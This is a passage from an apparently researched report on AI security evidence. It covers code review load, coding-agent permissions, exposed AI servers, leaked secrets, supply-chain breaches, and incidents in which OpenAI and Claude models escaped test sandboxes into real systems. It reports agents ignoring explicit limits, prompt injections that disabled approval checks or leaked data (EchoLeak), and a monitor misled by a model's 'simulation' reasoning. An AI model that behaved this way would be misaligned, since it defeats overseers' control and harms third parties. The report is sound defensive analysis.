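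### Human review as the bottleneck

He and colleagues studied human review at a company where agents write most of the code. The average active developer there opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46 times, to AI, because other things changed at the company over the same period. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

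Human reviewers didn't keep up. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated reviewers covered the shortfall, examining about 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

A simple model shows how much now depends on those automated reviewers. Suppose developers open N pull requests and a share f contain a security flaw. People properly review a share h and catch a flaw there with probability c. Automated reviewers examine a share a and catch a flaw with probability d. If the two kinds of review work independently, the number of flaws that get through is

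N × f × (1 − hc) × (1 − ad)

Suppose that 10% of pull requests contain a flaw (f) and that a proper human review catches 50% of flaws (c). Both values are invented. The other figures come from the company in the first section, where the share of pull requests that got a proper human review (h), meaning one with a written comment, fell from 39% to 21% while the number of pull requests (N) rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. If automated reviewers catch 60% of flaws, the number that get through rises from about 7 to about 14 for every 100 pull requests the company originally handled. If they catch only 20%, it rises from about 8 to about 23. A firm that lets automated review replace human review should therefore measure how many flaws the automated review catches, for example by planting some.

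AI-assisted code also often gets little review in open-source projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little history in a project got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true, since reviewers may approve many changes unread and spend longer on the ones they read.

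Careful review also costs far more than generating the code. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, puts the cost of each verified secure fix from Fable 5.1 at about $10, and the cost of the human time needed to review the whole run at about $7,800. Fable 5.1's scores imply about 67 secure fixes, so review would cost about $116 per secure fix. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, which sells an alternative to manual review, but the reasoning holds at other prices because reviewers have to read the insecure patches too, not knowing in advance which ones are safe.

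People who read AI-generated code can still miss its security flaws. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote the password check in Django, a popular web framework. The agent's code looked correct, but it returned an answer immediately when an account had no usable password, while the secure version deliberately takes as long as a normal check. An attacker can use the difference in timing to discover which usernames exist.

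Tarnwick has few engineers, so it should limit how much code they have to read carefully. They could review every change to login, payments or tenant records line by line, and rely on scanners and tests for changes to the portal's colours and wording.

### What a coding agent should be allowed to do

A coding agent also needs protection from what it reads. Strangers can put prompt injections in a project's bug reports, comments, package documentation and instruction files for agents. A coding agent is a valuable target because it can run commands and may have access to passwords.

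In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions in a project could make GitHub Copilot's agent edit a settings file so that it no longer needed the user's approval to run commands. The agent could then run an attacker's program. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the same problem can occur wherever an agent can change the file that restricts it.

Agents can also ignore limits even when no attacker is involved. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* reports that agents in its benchmark disregarded explicit instructions and searched the project's history for the original fix. Wu and colleagues avoided this by deleting the history and cutting off network access, so the restriction didn't depend on agents following instructions.

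Tarnwick can apply this with a few settings:

- The agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the project, with invented tenant records.
- It can propose changes, but the code server refuses to merge them until an engineer approves.
- It can reach the private package registry and no other outside address.
- It holds no passwords for the live portal.
- It can't edit its own settings, the scanner's rules or the scripts that build and publish the portal.

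The build scripts need protection because the system that runs them holds the passwords for publishing the portal. An agent that can change a script could make the system send those passwords elsewhere. The system also should not run a stranger's proposed change until someone has read it.

These limits prevent a bad instruction from becoming a break-in while the agent is working, whichever model Tarnwick uses, but they don't make the agent's code any safer for tenants.

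### Official advice

The main official documents on AI security contain little about generated code, but the French and German cyber security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published a separate guide, *AI Coding Assistants*, in October 2024. They advise organisations to analyse the risks before introducing an assistant and to have developers check the code it generates. They also warn about invented packages and injected instructions. Their most demanding recommendation is to expand quality assurance teams in line with the extra code developers produce.

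The company that He and colleagues studied fell well short of that advice. The guide predates most of today's coding agents and rests on expert judgement. Its staffing recommendation seems sound in light of later evidence on review, but few companies that adopt AI to save labour will want to follow it.

NIST's general framework for secure software development also applies, whether a person or a model writes the code. It recommends reviewing or analysing the code and testing the running program. A customer can ask a supplier for evidence of both without knowing which parts a model wrote.

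### AI tools that find and repair flaws

Models may ease the pressure on reviewers by repairing code as well as writing it. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 and repaired 43 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. As of November 2026, the three best models scored about 78% to 80% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and patching security bugs.

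These scores are much higher than those for writing secure code from scratch, perhaps because telling a model to look for a flaw focuses it on security. Sinanan-Singh's lower figure shows that results still depend on which flaws the testers choose. Attackers can also use models to find flaws. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute rated GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. A firm that doesn't scan its public website for vulnerabilities should therefore expect others to do so.

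An automatic repair can break a feature or hide a flaw without removing it, so it needs as much checking as new code. Tarnwick can use the benchmark designers' method and require every repair to come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The engineer then has to read the test and confirm that it simulates a realistic attack. For the portal's missing access check, such a test would take a few lines.

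## What scans of live systems and code repositories show

Scans of the internet and of public code repositories cover what people have deployed, whereas benchmarks measure code that nobody has put into service, and researchers run most laboratory attacks on machines they set up themselves. The scans have found more than ten thousand AI servers open to strangers at any one time and millions of leaked passwords and keys, but fewer than a hundred published vulnerabilities have been traced to AI. That last count is small partly because AI-written code is hard to identify. Malicious models are also hard to count, because a scanner finds only the malware it recognises.

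### How researchers count

An internet-wide scan tries the same port, a numbered entrance to a computer, on every public IPv4 address. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, normally uses port 11434. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned that port every day for a year. They counted an address as exposed if it replied as an Ollama server would, because it had done so without requiring a password. They then requested its list of models but never prompted a model to generate anything.

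Programs that mine repositories search public commits (saved sets of changes to code) for text that matches, for example, a cloud company's key format. They can also search for the signature that some coding agents add to commits they helped write, then compare those commits with the rest.

Both methods have known biases. A scanner can't easily tell a company's live system from a student's test server. It also picks up honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers run to attract and study attackers. In repositories, AI-generated code carries a signature only if the tool adds one and the developer leaves it in, so some of it is counted as human work. Many of the figures also come from companies that sell remedies for the problems they report and benefit from publishing large numbers.

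### Inference servers without a password

Xu and colleagues found 16,059 exposed Ollama addresses on 13 February 2026, the last day of their scan, up from 10,473 a year earlier. Over the whole year, they found 152,137. The yearly total is much higher because half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and 26% on only one, so a scan on any one day misses most of them. A home server whose address changes can also be counted several times.

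Decoys can inflate a scan's count. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) first counted 21,100 Ollama hosts on one day in September 2025. More than half were in a single Amazon network, where over 70% of the hosts appeared to run 49 or more services each. No host at Hetzner, another large hosting company, ran more than 26. Censys, which sells exposure monitoring, suspected decoys and removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. About 1,500 of these answered a question Censys sent to their models.

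Xu and colleagues' method has no step for removing decoys. The Amazon decoys probably had little effect on their results, since Amazon accounts for less than 2% of their observations, but the data may include others. The most common Ollama version in their data dates from 2024 and lacks the fix for a flaw that lets attackers run code. The researchers attribute this to neglect, but some of those servers could also be decoys, because a vulnerable version attracts attackers.

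Other totals vary even more. Cisco, which sells network security products, used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, added up results from 293 days of scanning.

| Source | Period | Ollama addresses or hosts | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2025 | About 1,100 | A Shodan search; about 20% were hosting models |
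| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys | All ports |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 | The default port only |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 | Every address found on any day |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | Every host found, 36% of them only once |

The best estimate for any one day is therefore between 10,000 and 17,000. The larger totals show how often people make the mistake.

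A stranger who reaches an open Ollama server can use its computing power and delete its models. SentinelLABS reports that over 48% of hosts advertise "tool-calling", but an Ollama model only outputs a tool call, and a separate program has to carry it out. The label doesn't show that any tool is connected, so SentinelLABS probably overstates the danger when it says tool-calling lets these hosts run code and use other systems.

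Default settings explain much of the exposure. Ollama, which has no built-in password, normally accepts connections only from its own computer, but the standard instructions for running it in a container open it to every network the machine is on. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, written for Intruder, a company that sells vulnerability scanning, Marr found more than 5,200 Ollama servers, of which 1,652 (about 32%) had no authentication. The share was 0.2% (24 of more than 12,000) for Open WebUI, a chat interface that asks for an account by default. For Flowise and Langflow, two tools for building AI applications, it was 3.5% and about 8%.

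Warning each owner would achieve less than changing the defaults, because the owners keep changing and few of them maintain their servers. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues found that at most 2.9% of vulnerable addresses were running a fixed version by the end of the study. Ten cloud and hosting companies account for 47% of the observations, so alerts from those companies to their customers could reach the owners of many of these servers.

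AI software as a whole is also becoming more visible online. Censys (2026) found 294,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools by mid-2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. These counts include any tools that can be reached but require a login, so they don't measure the number of open servers.

### Model Context Protocol servers

MCP servers give agents their tools. The most careful count of those that lack authentication comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They collected 28,715 candidates from two device search engines, sent each the message that opens an MCP session, and confirmed 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (41%) offered their tools without authentication.

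Most of the open servers that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 41% figure therefore measures how often a login is missing and doesn't measure how often anything valuable is exposed.

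Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports a larger population of 12,520 services on 8,758 addresses on 28 April 2026, and more than 21,000 services by 6 May. Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase was probably servers that already existed. Tool names suggested that 687 services offered control of the underlying system, and about 90 had a tool called something like "run_command". Censys didn't try to use any of them, so some may not run commands from outsiders. It also found a server called "prod-corp-mcp-server" that offered what looked like a company's passwords and keys, but concluded that it was most likely a decoy.

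In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested 414 live servers in July 2026 and reported 68 vulnerabilities, including database injection. The paper also reports that 91.8% of servers lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to log in and grant access, but a server without OAuth may still require a key. In Zhou and colleagues' sample, 70% of servers lacked OAuth but only 41% had no authentication at all. Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run system commands. Censys had counted the same number of system-control services in a much larger group, so Padilla's figure shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

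Counts from public registries include many servers that hardly anyone uses. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) searched the code of 14,353 registered servers in August 2026 for risky patterns, which it treats as "risk indicators", not proven flaws. Half of the servers had no stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. About 41% of servers in the registry had published more than one version, so a server may well change after a firm has vetted it.

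### Malicious files on model hubs

Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of how many models on public hubs contain malware. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found four such models on Hugging Face, at least one of which opened a connection that let an attacker control the victim's computer. Hugging Face removed that model within two days.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) reports 1,699,968 models on the hub. Dividing four by 1.7 million would give a reassuring but meaningless rate, because a detector finds only the malware it recognises in the models it examines, and the hub may already have removed other malicious models.

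Researchers can measure the use of unsafe formats much more reliably. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads offered their models only as pickle files, which can run code when loaded. These repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Nearly all of these files are presumably harmless, but a firm that refuses pickle files, as Tarnwick should, will have to do without some popular models or convert them in a sandbox.

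None of these figures covers backdoors in the weights themselves, which scanners for malicious code can't see.

### Leaked secrets in AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian (2026), which sells secret detection, found about 29 million newly leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, on public GitHub in 2025. This was 34% more than the year before. Commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

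The comparison doesn't control for developer skill or type of project. Coding agents attract beginners, who may not know that a key shouldn't be in the code. People who use coding agents may also build more applications that need keys to call AI services. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024.

It controls for the number of commits but not for their size, which could explain much of the gap. Suppose every line of code is equally likely to contain a secret, and commits made with an agent are twice as long as average. If an average commit has a 1.5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance for one made with an agent is

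1 − (1 − 0.015)² ≈ 3.0%

That figure is close to the 3.2% GitGuardian measured, even though the agent's code has no more leaks per line. The assumption is plausible, since at the company studied by He and colleagues, pull requests grew longer as agents took over more of the work. A fairer test would follow the same developers on the same projects and count leaks per thousand lines.

GitGuardian itself warns against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers still decide what to publish.

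### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Vibe Security Radar (2026), a public tracker from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), finds the commit that fixed each published vulnerability and uses the project's history to identify the commit that introduced it. It then checks the earlier commit for an AI tool's signature and has a language model judge whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

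Georgia Tech SSLab had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools by 24 March 2026, out of 46,831 advisories since May 2025. That is about 0.17% of all the advisories, but only 24% of them had a fix to trace, and the 78 are about 0.7% of those.

Even the higher figure is too low, because many projects contain no trace of the AI that helped write them. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) quotes Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, as saying that the count is a lower bound and not a ratio. Zhao's example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that appears to have been written largely by prompting AI. It has more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

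OpenClaw also shows how many flaws can turn up in software built mostly by prompting. But it is a single project, and its 300 advisories partly reflect how many people have looked for flaws. Without a similar hand-written project that has been examined as closely, nobody can tell how many of those flaws are due to AI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that the monthly count of AI-linked vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The count may have risen because developers are publishing more AI-generated code, leaving more signatures in it or finding more of its flaws. The tracker has no comparison group and doesn't adjust for developer skill, project type or volume of code, so it can't show whether AI-generated code is more dangerous than other code.

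### Ordinary failures and AI-specific ones

These scans mostly find problems familiar from other software, such as missing passwords, published keys and outdated programs. The consequences differ for AI systems, where an intruder can delete a model or use an agent's tools, but the remedies are the same as for a database.

Some login flaws on MCP servers are more specific to AI. Users connect to these servers from many editors, chat programs and agents, so servers often let any program register itself as a client. An attacker can register too, then send a victim a link that requests access to the victim's account. If the server's checks are weak, it may give the attacker that access. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found flaws in this kind of registration on 96.6% of them. The rate for all MCP servers is probably lower, because they chose servers that allow such registration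 and had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls.

Field data on AI-generated code fit the benchmarks better than the small totals suggest. The benchmarks use tasks chosen to be risky, while the Georgia Tech tracker covers only flaws that someone has found, published and fixed in public code. If a tenant discovered the missing access check in Tarnwick's private portal, the flaw would probably never appear in the tracker. The tracker does link a similar vulnerability to Claude Code, which let anyone become an administrator of MyTube, a video application, without logging in. Access control was also one of the weakest areas for agents in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

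Scans can't measure how often prompt injection or Rowhammer attacks succeed, because neither leaves traces that an outsider can see. Their absence from these counts doesn't show that they are rare. Tarnwick should check for missing passwords first, because they are common and take little skill to exploit. An engineer can test for this by trying to reach the firm's model server from a phone on a mobile network. If the server responds without requiring a login, it will respond to anyone else on the internet too.

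## What security incidents show

Incident reports describe what intruders did, which scans rarely show. In most known cases at AI companies, the intruders got in through a supplier, a stolen key or a poorly isolated test environment. These are familiar weaknesses, although in 2026 some of the intruders were AI agents.

### Has anyone stolen a model's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. Given two earlier incidents, this statement makes most sense if it refers only to break-ins at the leading developers of closed models. In 2022, the weights of an image model from NovelAI, a small American company, circulated online after a break-in that the company confirmed. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had shared with approved researchers.

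Fireworks AI, which runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions in October 2026. The company found that the first affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese trade report by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights.

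At least one company has confirmed that intruders reached its customers' partly trained weights. It is unclear whether they took complete copies. No leading developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a finished closed model, but a developer might not notice or announce a theft.

The intruders first used internal Fireworks credentials. Later that month, they broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and used that access to run their own program on the machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). According to 杨, Fireworks detected this second intrusion the same day. It replaced the affected credentials, removed excess privileges and narrowed the network routes between its systems. It also moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment and temporarily stopped customers from uploading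 and downloading datasets themselves.

The best-documented theft from a leading developer involved know-how. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs its clusters while secretly working with companies in China. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's monitoring did not stop him for about a year. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look as if he was there.

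Google discovered the full extent of the copying only after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and referred the case to law enforcement. The case supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' view that developers have to protect their insights as well as their weights.

Other intruders want to use a model rather than copy it. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The group reached it through the systems of an Anthropic supplier. One member had legitimate access to some Anthropic models as a contractor, and the group guessed the new model's location from the naming pattern of earlier ones. Anthropic said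 it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the supplier's environment. The supplier's access controls failed, and a journalist's source revealed the incident. Encrypting the weights would not have prevented it, because the model was answering requests normally.

Criminals do the same for money by stealing customers' keys to AI services and reselling the access, which is called LLMjacking. Greig reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. Tarnwick could limit such losses by capping spending on each key.

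### How one supplier exposes many companies

LiteLLM is a free program that lets an application call many companies' models through one interface, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it in Python's public package registry. They had obtained the project's publishing credentials by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran without requiring a specific version. The malicious versions searched each computer they were installed on for passwords and cloud keys and sent them to the attackers.

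An engineer noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed his computer. Without the bug, the theft could have continued much longer. The registry blocked the package within hours, and the maintainers replaced their credentials and paused new releases. Pinning software to fixed versions would have protected LiteLLM from the altered scanner and LiteLLM's users from the two bad releases.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. The Bloomberg report on Mythos Preview said data from the Mercor breach had also revealed the naming pattern the forum group used. If that is right, a flaw in how one project installed a scanner indirectly contributed to the group's use of a highly restricted model.

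The Fireworks breach spread in a similar way. Inc. Russia reports that Uber notified almost 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen personal details such as their names, addresses and licence numbers. Notion, which makes software for documents and notes, said the breach affected fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. An attacker also obtained an access key that the code editor company Cursor had given Fireworks. The attacker found further credentials among the exposed information and used them to publish a malicious extension, which put the code of Cursor's users at risk.

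The intruders reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, and Greig reports that Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November. It did not say until 6 November that the intruders might have accessed Notion's customer data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks, deleted the data it had there and turned off the feature that used it.

Fireworks may have reduced the damage by not storing customer data. According to 杨, the company says that its service for answering requests keeps none by default, and that it has found no evidence that prompts or answers leaked. This is the company's own account of an unfinished investigation, but an intruder can't read conversations that the server discarded before the break-in.

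A supplier can expose an AI company's customers even if it runs no AI. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's developer website. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the exposed details, but no passwords or payment information. These details could still help someone write a convincing phishing email to a developer who holds valuable keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

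Tarnwick should keep a list of the keys it has given each supplier, what each key opens and how to cancel it. If a supplier reports a breach on a Friday evening, the firm can then shut the supplier out in minutes.

### An assistant that leaked and a site nobody checked

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers before the details became public in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing a prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow its instructions and leak confidential information through a link that loaded automatically, so the employee did not have to click on anything.

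In EchoLeak, the researchers got past both Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links. The product lacked a barrier between text from strangers and a company's private files. The same barrier would protect Tarnwick's assistant. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak shows that a widely used product had the weakness, but it is not an example of criminals exploiting it.

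Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a clearer case of AI-generated code failing. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of the code himself. Within days, researchers at Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's whole database, because it had no rules about which user could see which record. The database contained private messages, about 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Wiz told the founder, who fixed the flaw within hours with the researchers' help.

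This is the same mistake as the missing access check in Tarnwick's portal, but it affected every record at once. One case isn't enough to show that AI caused the failure, since human programmers have also left many databases open. But nobody who understood the database seems to have reviewed the code before strangers began using it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though no person had told them to. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

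The isolation failed at a shared internal server. OpenAI had cut the test machines off from the internet but let them install software packages through this server, which had internet access and also connected tests that were supposed to be separate. As with the NVIDIA toolkit flaw, the sandbox depended on a helper program that trusted the code inside the sandbox.

Monitoring also failed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test in which a model had tools. One team did see unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. They rebuilt the package server, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)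 reports several such warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the activity before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site, which matters to every firm that downloads them. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

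OpenAI later tested the safeguards it uses in its public products against a record of the events, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that they would have prevented the incident. Even if that is right, a developer can't measure how dangerous a model is at hacking while a filter blocks its attempts, so the sandbox has to be strongest in the tests where the model's other protections are off.

### The Claude evaluation incidents

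OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts of hacking tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

An outside company had built all the tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* identifies it as Irregular, an Israeli start-up. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic had relied largely on that configuration as its only layer of defence, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

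In a September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the earliest incident, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have found the incidents. He also objected that the company had not released its logs. The company had not told him how many times its models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

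In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Its original search had missed the relevant transcripts, and staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The longest delay was therefore about seven months, more than twice as long as Casar had thought. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

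Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, but some tests need a connection, so testers also have to be able to stop a model that goes beyond its task. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### The new rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

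Both companies published changes in August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) introduced stricter controls for its most capable models, and OpenAI added details in a post on 18 August.

| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes | Stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model | Stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests, which new models then try to escape |
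| Network access | Layers of separation, so that one compromised program can't open a route to the internet | All outbound traffic from computing clusters blocked by default |
| Weights | More protection and encryption | Fewer people and programs with standing access |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks on every token, which alert staff to suspicious activity | A classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
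| Outside testers | Recommended controls | A set of practices that testers must commit to |

The monitoring systems differ in how quickly they act. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. A one-hour response would have stopped most of the Hugging Face intrusion, which lasted for days, but an agent could still do a lot of damage in an hour. Anthropic's classifier is faster because it acts before the tool call, but a false alarm then ends legitimate work before anyone has reviewed it.

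OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to save that computing power, which is a reason for outsiders to verify that the monitoring stays on.

Anthropic's requirements for outside testers are the most specific of the new rules. They apply to organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

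- The test runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the tester checks this before every test.
- Before testing begins, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution, because agents with an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
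- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stops the test if the model exceeds its limits.

Checking that tasks have solutions is a sensible addition that an ordinary security standard would probably leave out. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the Hugging Face incident had never been solved by any of its models.

Not all of these measures were responses to the incidents. OpenAI told reporters that its safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since it was also preparing for Astra, a more capable model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic began much of its work on weights and network access in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents.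 In its security efforts, it had overlooked tests run by other companies, where the failures happened.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

Anthropic's figures would not help Tarnwick estimate the risk from its own assistant, because the calculated rate of breakouts depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. The three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved six test runs out of 141,000, or about one in 23,500. With the fourth incident and the wider search, the figure becomes seven out of 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is lower because it includes far more transcripts in which a model had no opportunity to attack anyone, not because the models behaved better.

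The number of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic found its cases only after another company's disclosure prompted it to search, and its first search missed one. Companies that haven't searched can truthfully say they know of no incidents. Developers that keep good logs and are willing to publish what they find may therefore look worse than those that do neither.

Independent reviews can leave out important events. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That excludes the warning in late May and the decision to resume testing after 5 July, so the review could not establish why the company failed to act sooner. METR's broader agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents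 and lets employees share confidential information.

The best evidence on the new controls comes from replaying old incidents. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the malicious package incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the harm as imaginary. Monitors that judge actions and network traffic are less prone to this error.

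A successful replay is encouraging but weak evidence, because the designers knew what they were looking for and had very few cases. A monitor that catches only 37% of such incidents would catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Future incidents may also look different. In a more informative test, outsiders would design new escape attempts, run them without warning the monitoring staff, and publish how many succeeded and how long each took to detect.

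## What surveys, company disclosures and audits show

Outsiders depend mostly on organisations' own accounts to learn how many have the recommended defences, because incident reports show only how defences fail. Most British businesses that use AI report no security practices for it. The leading developers describe much stronger protection for their weights, but little of this has been publicly verified.

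### Surveys of organisations that use AI

The best sample comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the UK's technology department. DSIT surveyed random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Among businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Of these three groups combined, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI, another 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

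The 24% includes businesses that had not started using AI, so the figure for actual users could be higher. The three groups make up 31% of businesses, and 24% of 31% is about 7.4%. Even if all the businesses with such practices were already using AI, they would be about 35% of users (7.4% out of 21%), and the other 65% of users would have reported no such practices.

The wording is broad enough that either a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot or a full set of access controls could count as a practice. The survey's general questions are more specific and cover several of the controls that official guidance on AI also recommends.

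| Control | All businesses | Medium (50–249 staff) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Any two-factor login | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Policy to install security updates within 14 days | 34% | 56% | 73% |
| Security monitoring tools or monitoring of users | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Review of risks from immediate suppliers | 15% | 30% | 48% |

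A business with no list of its critical assets is unlikely to have an inventory of its AI systems. Large firms are better organised but have more to track. In a June 2026 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, larger businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how much AI they used.

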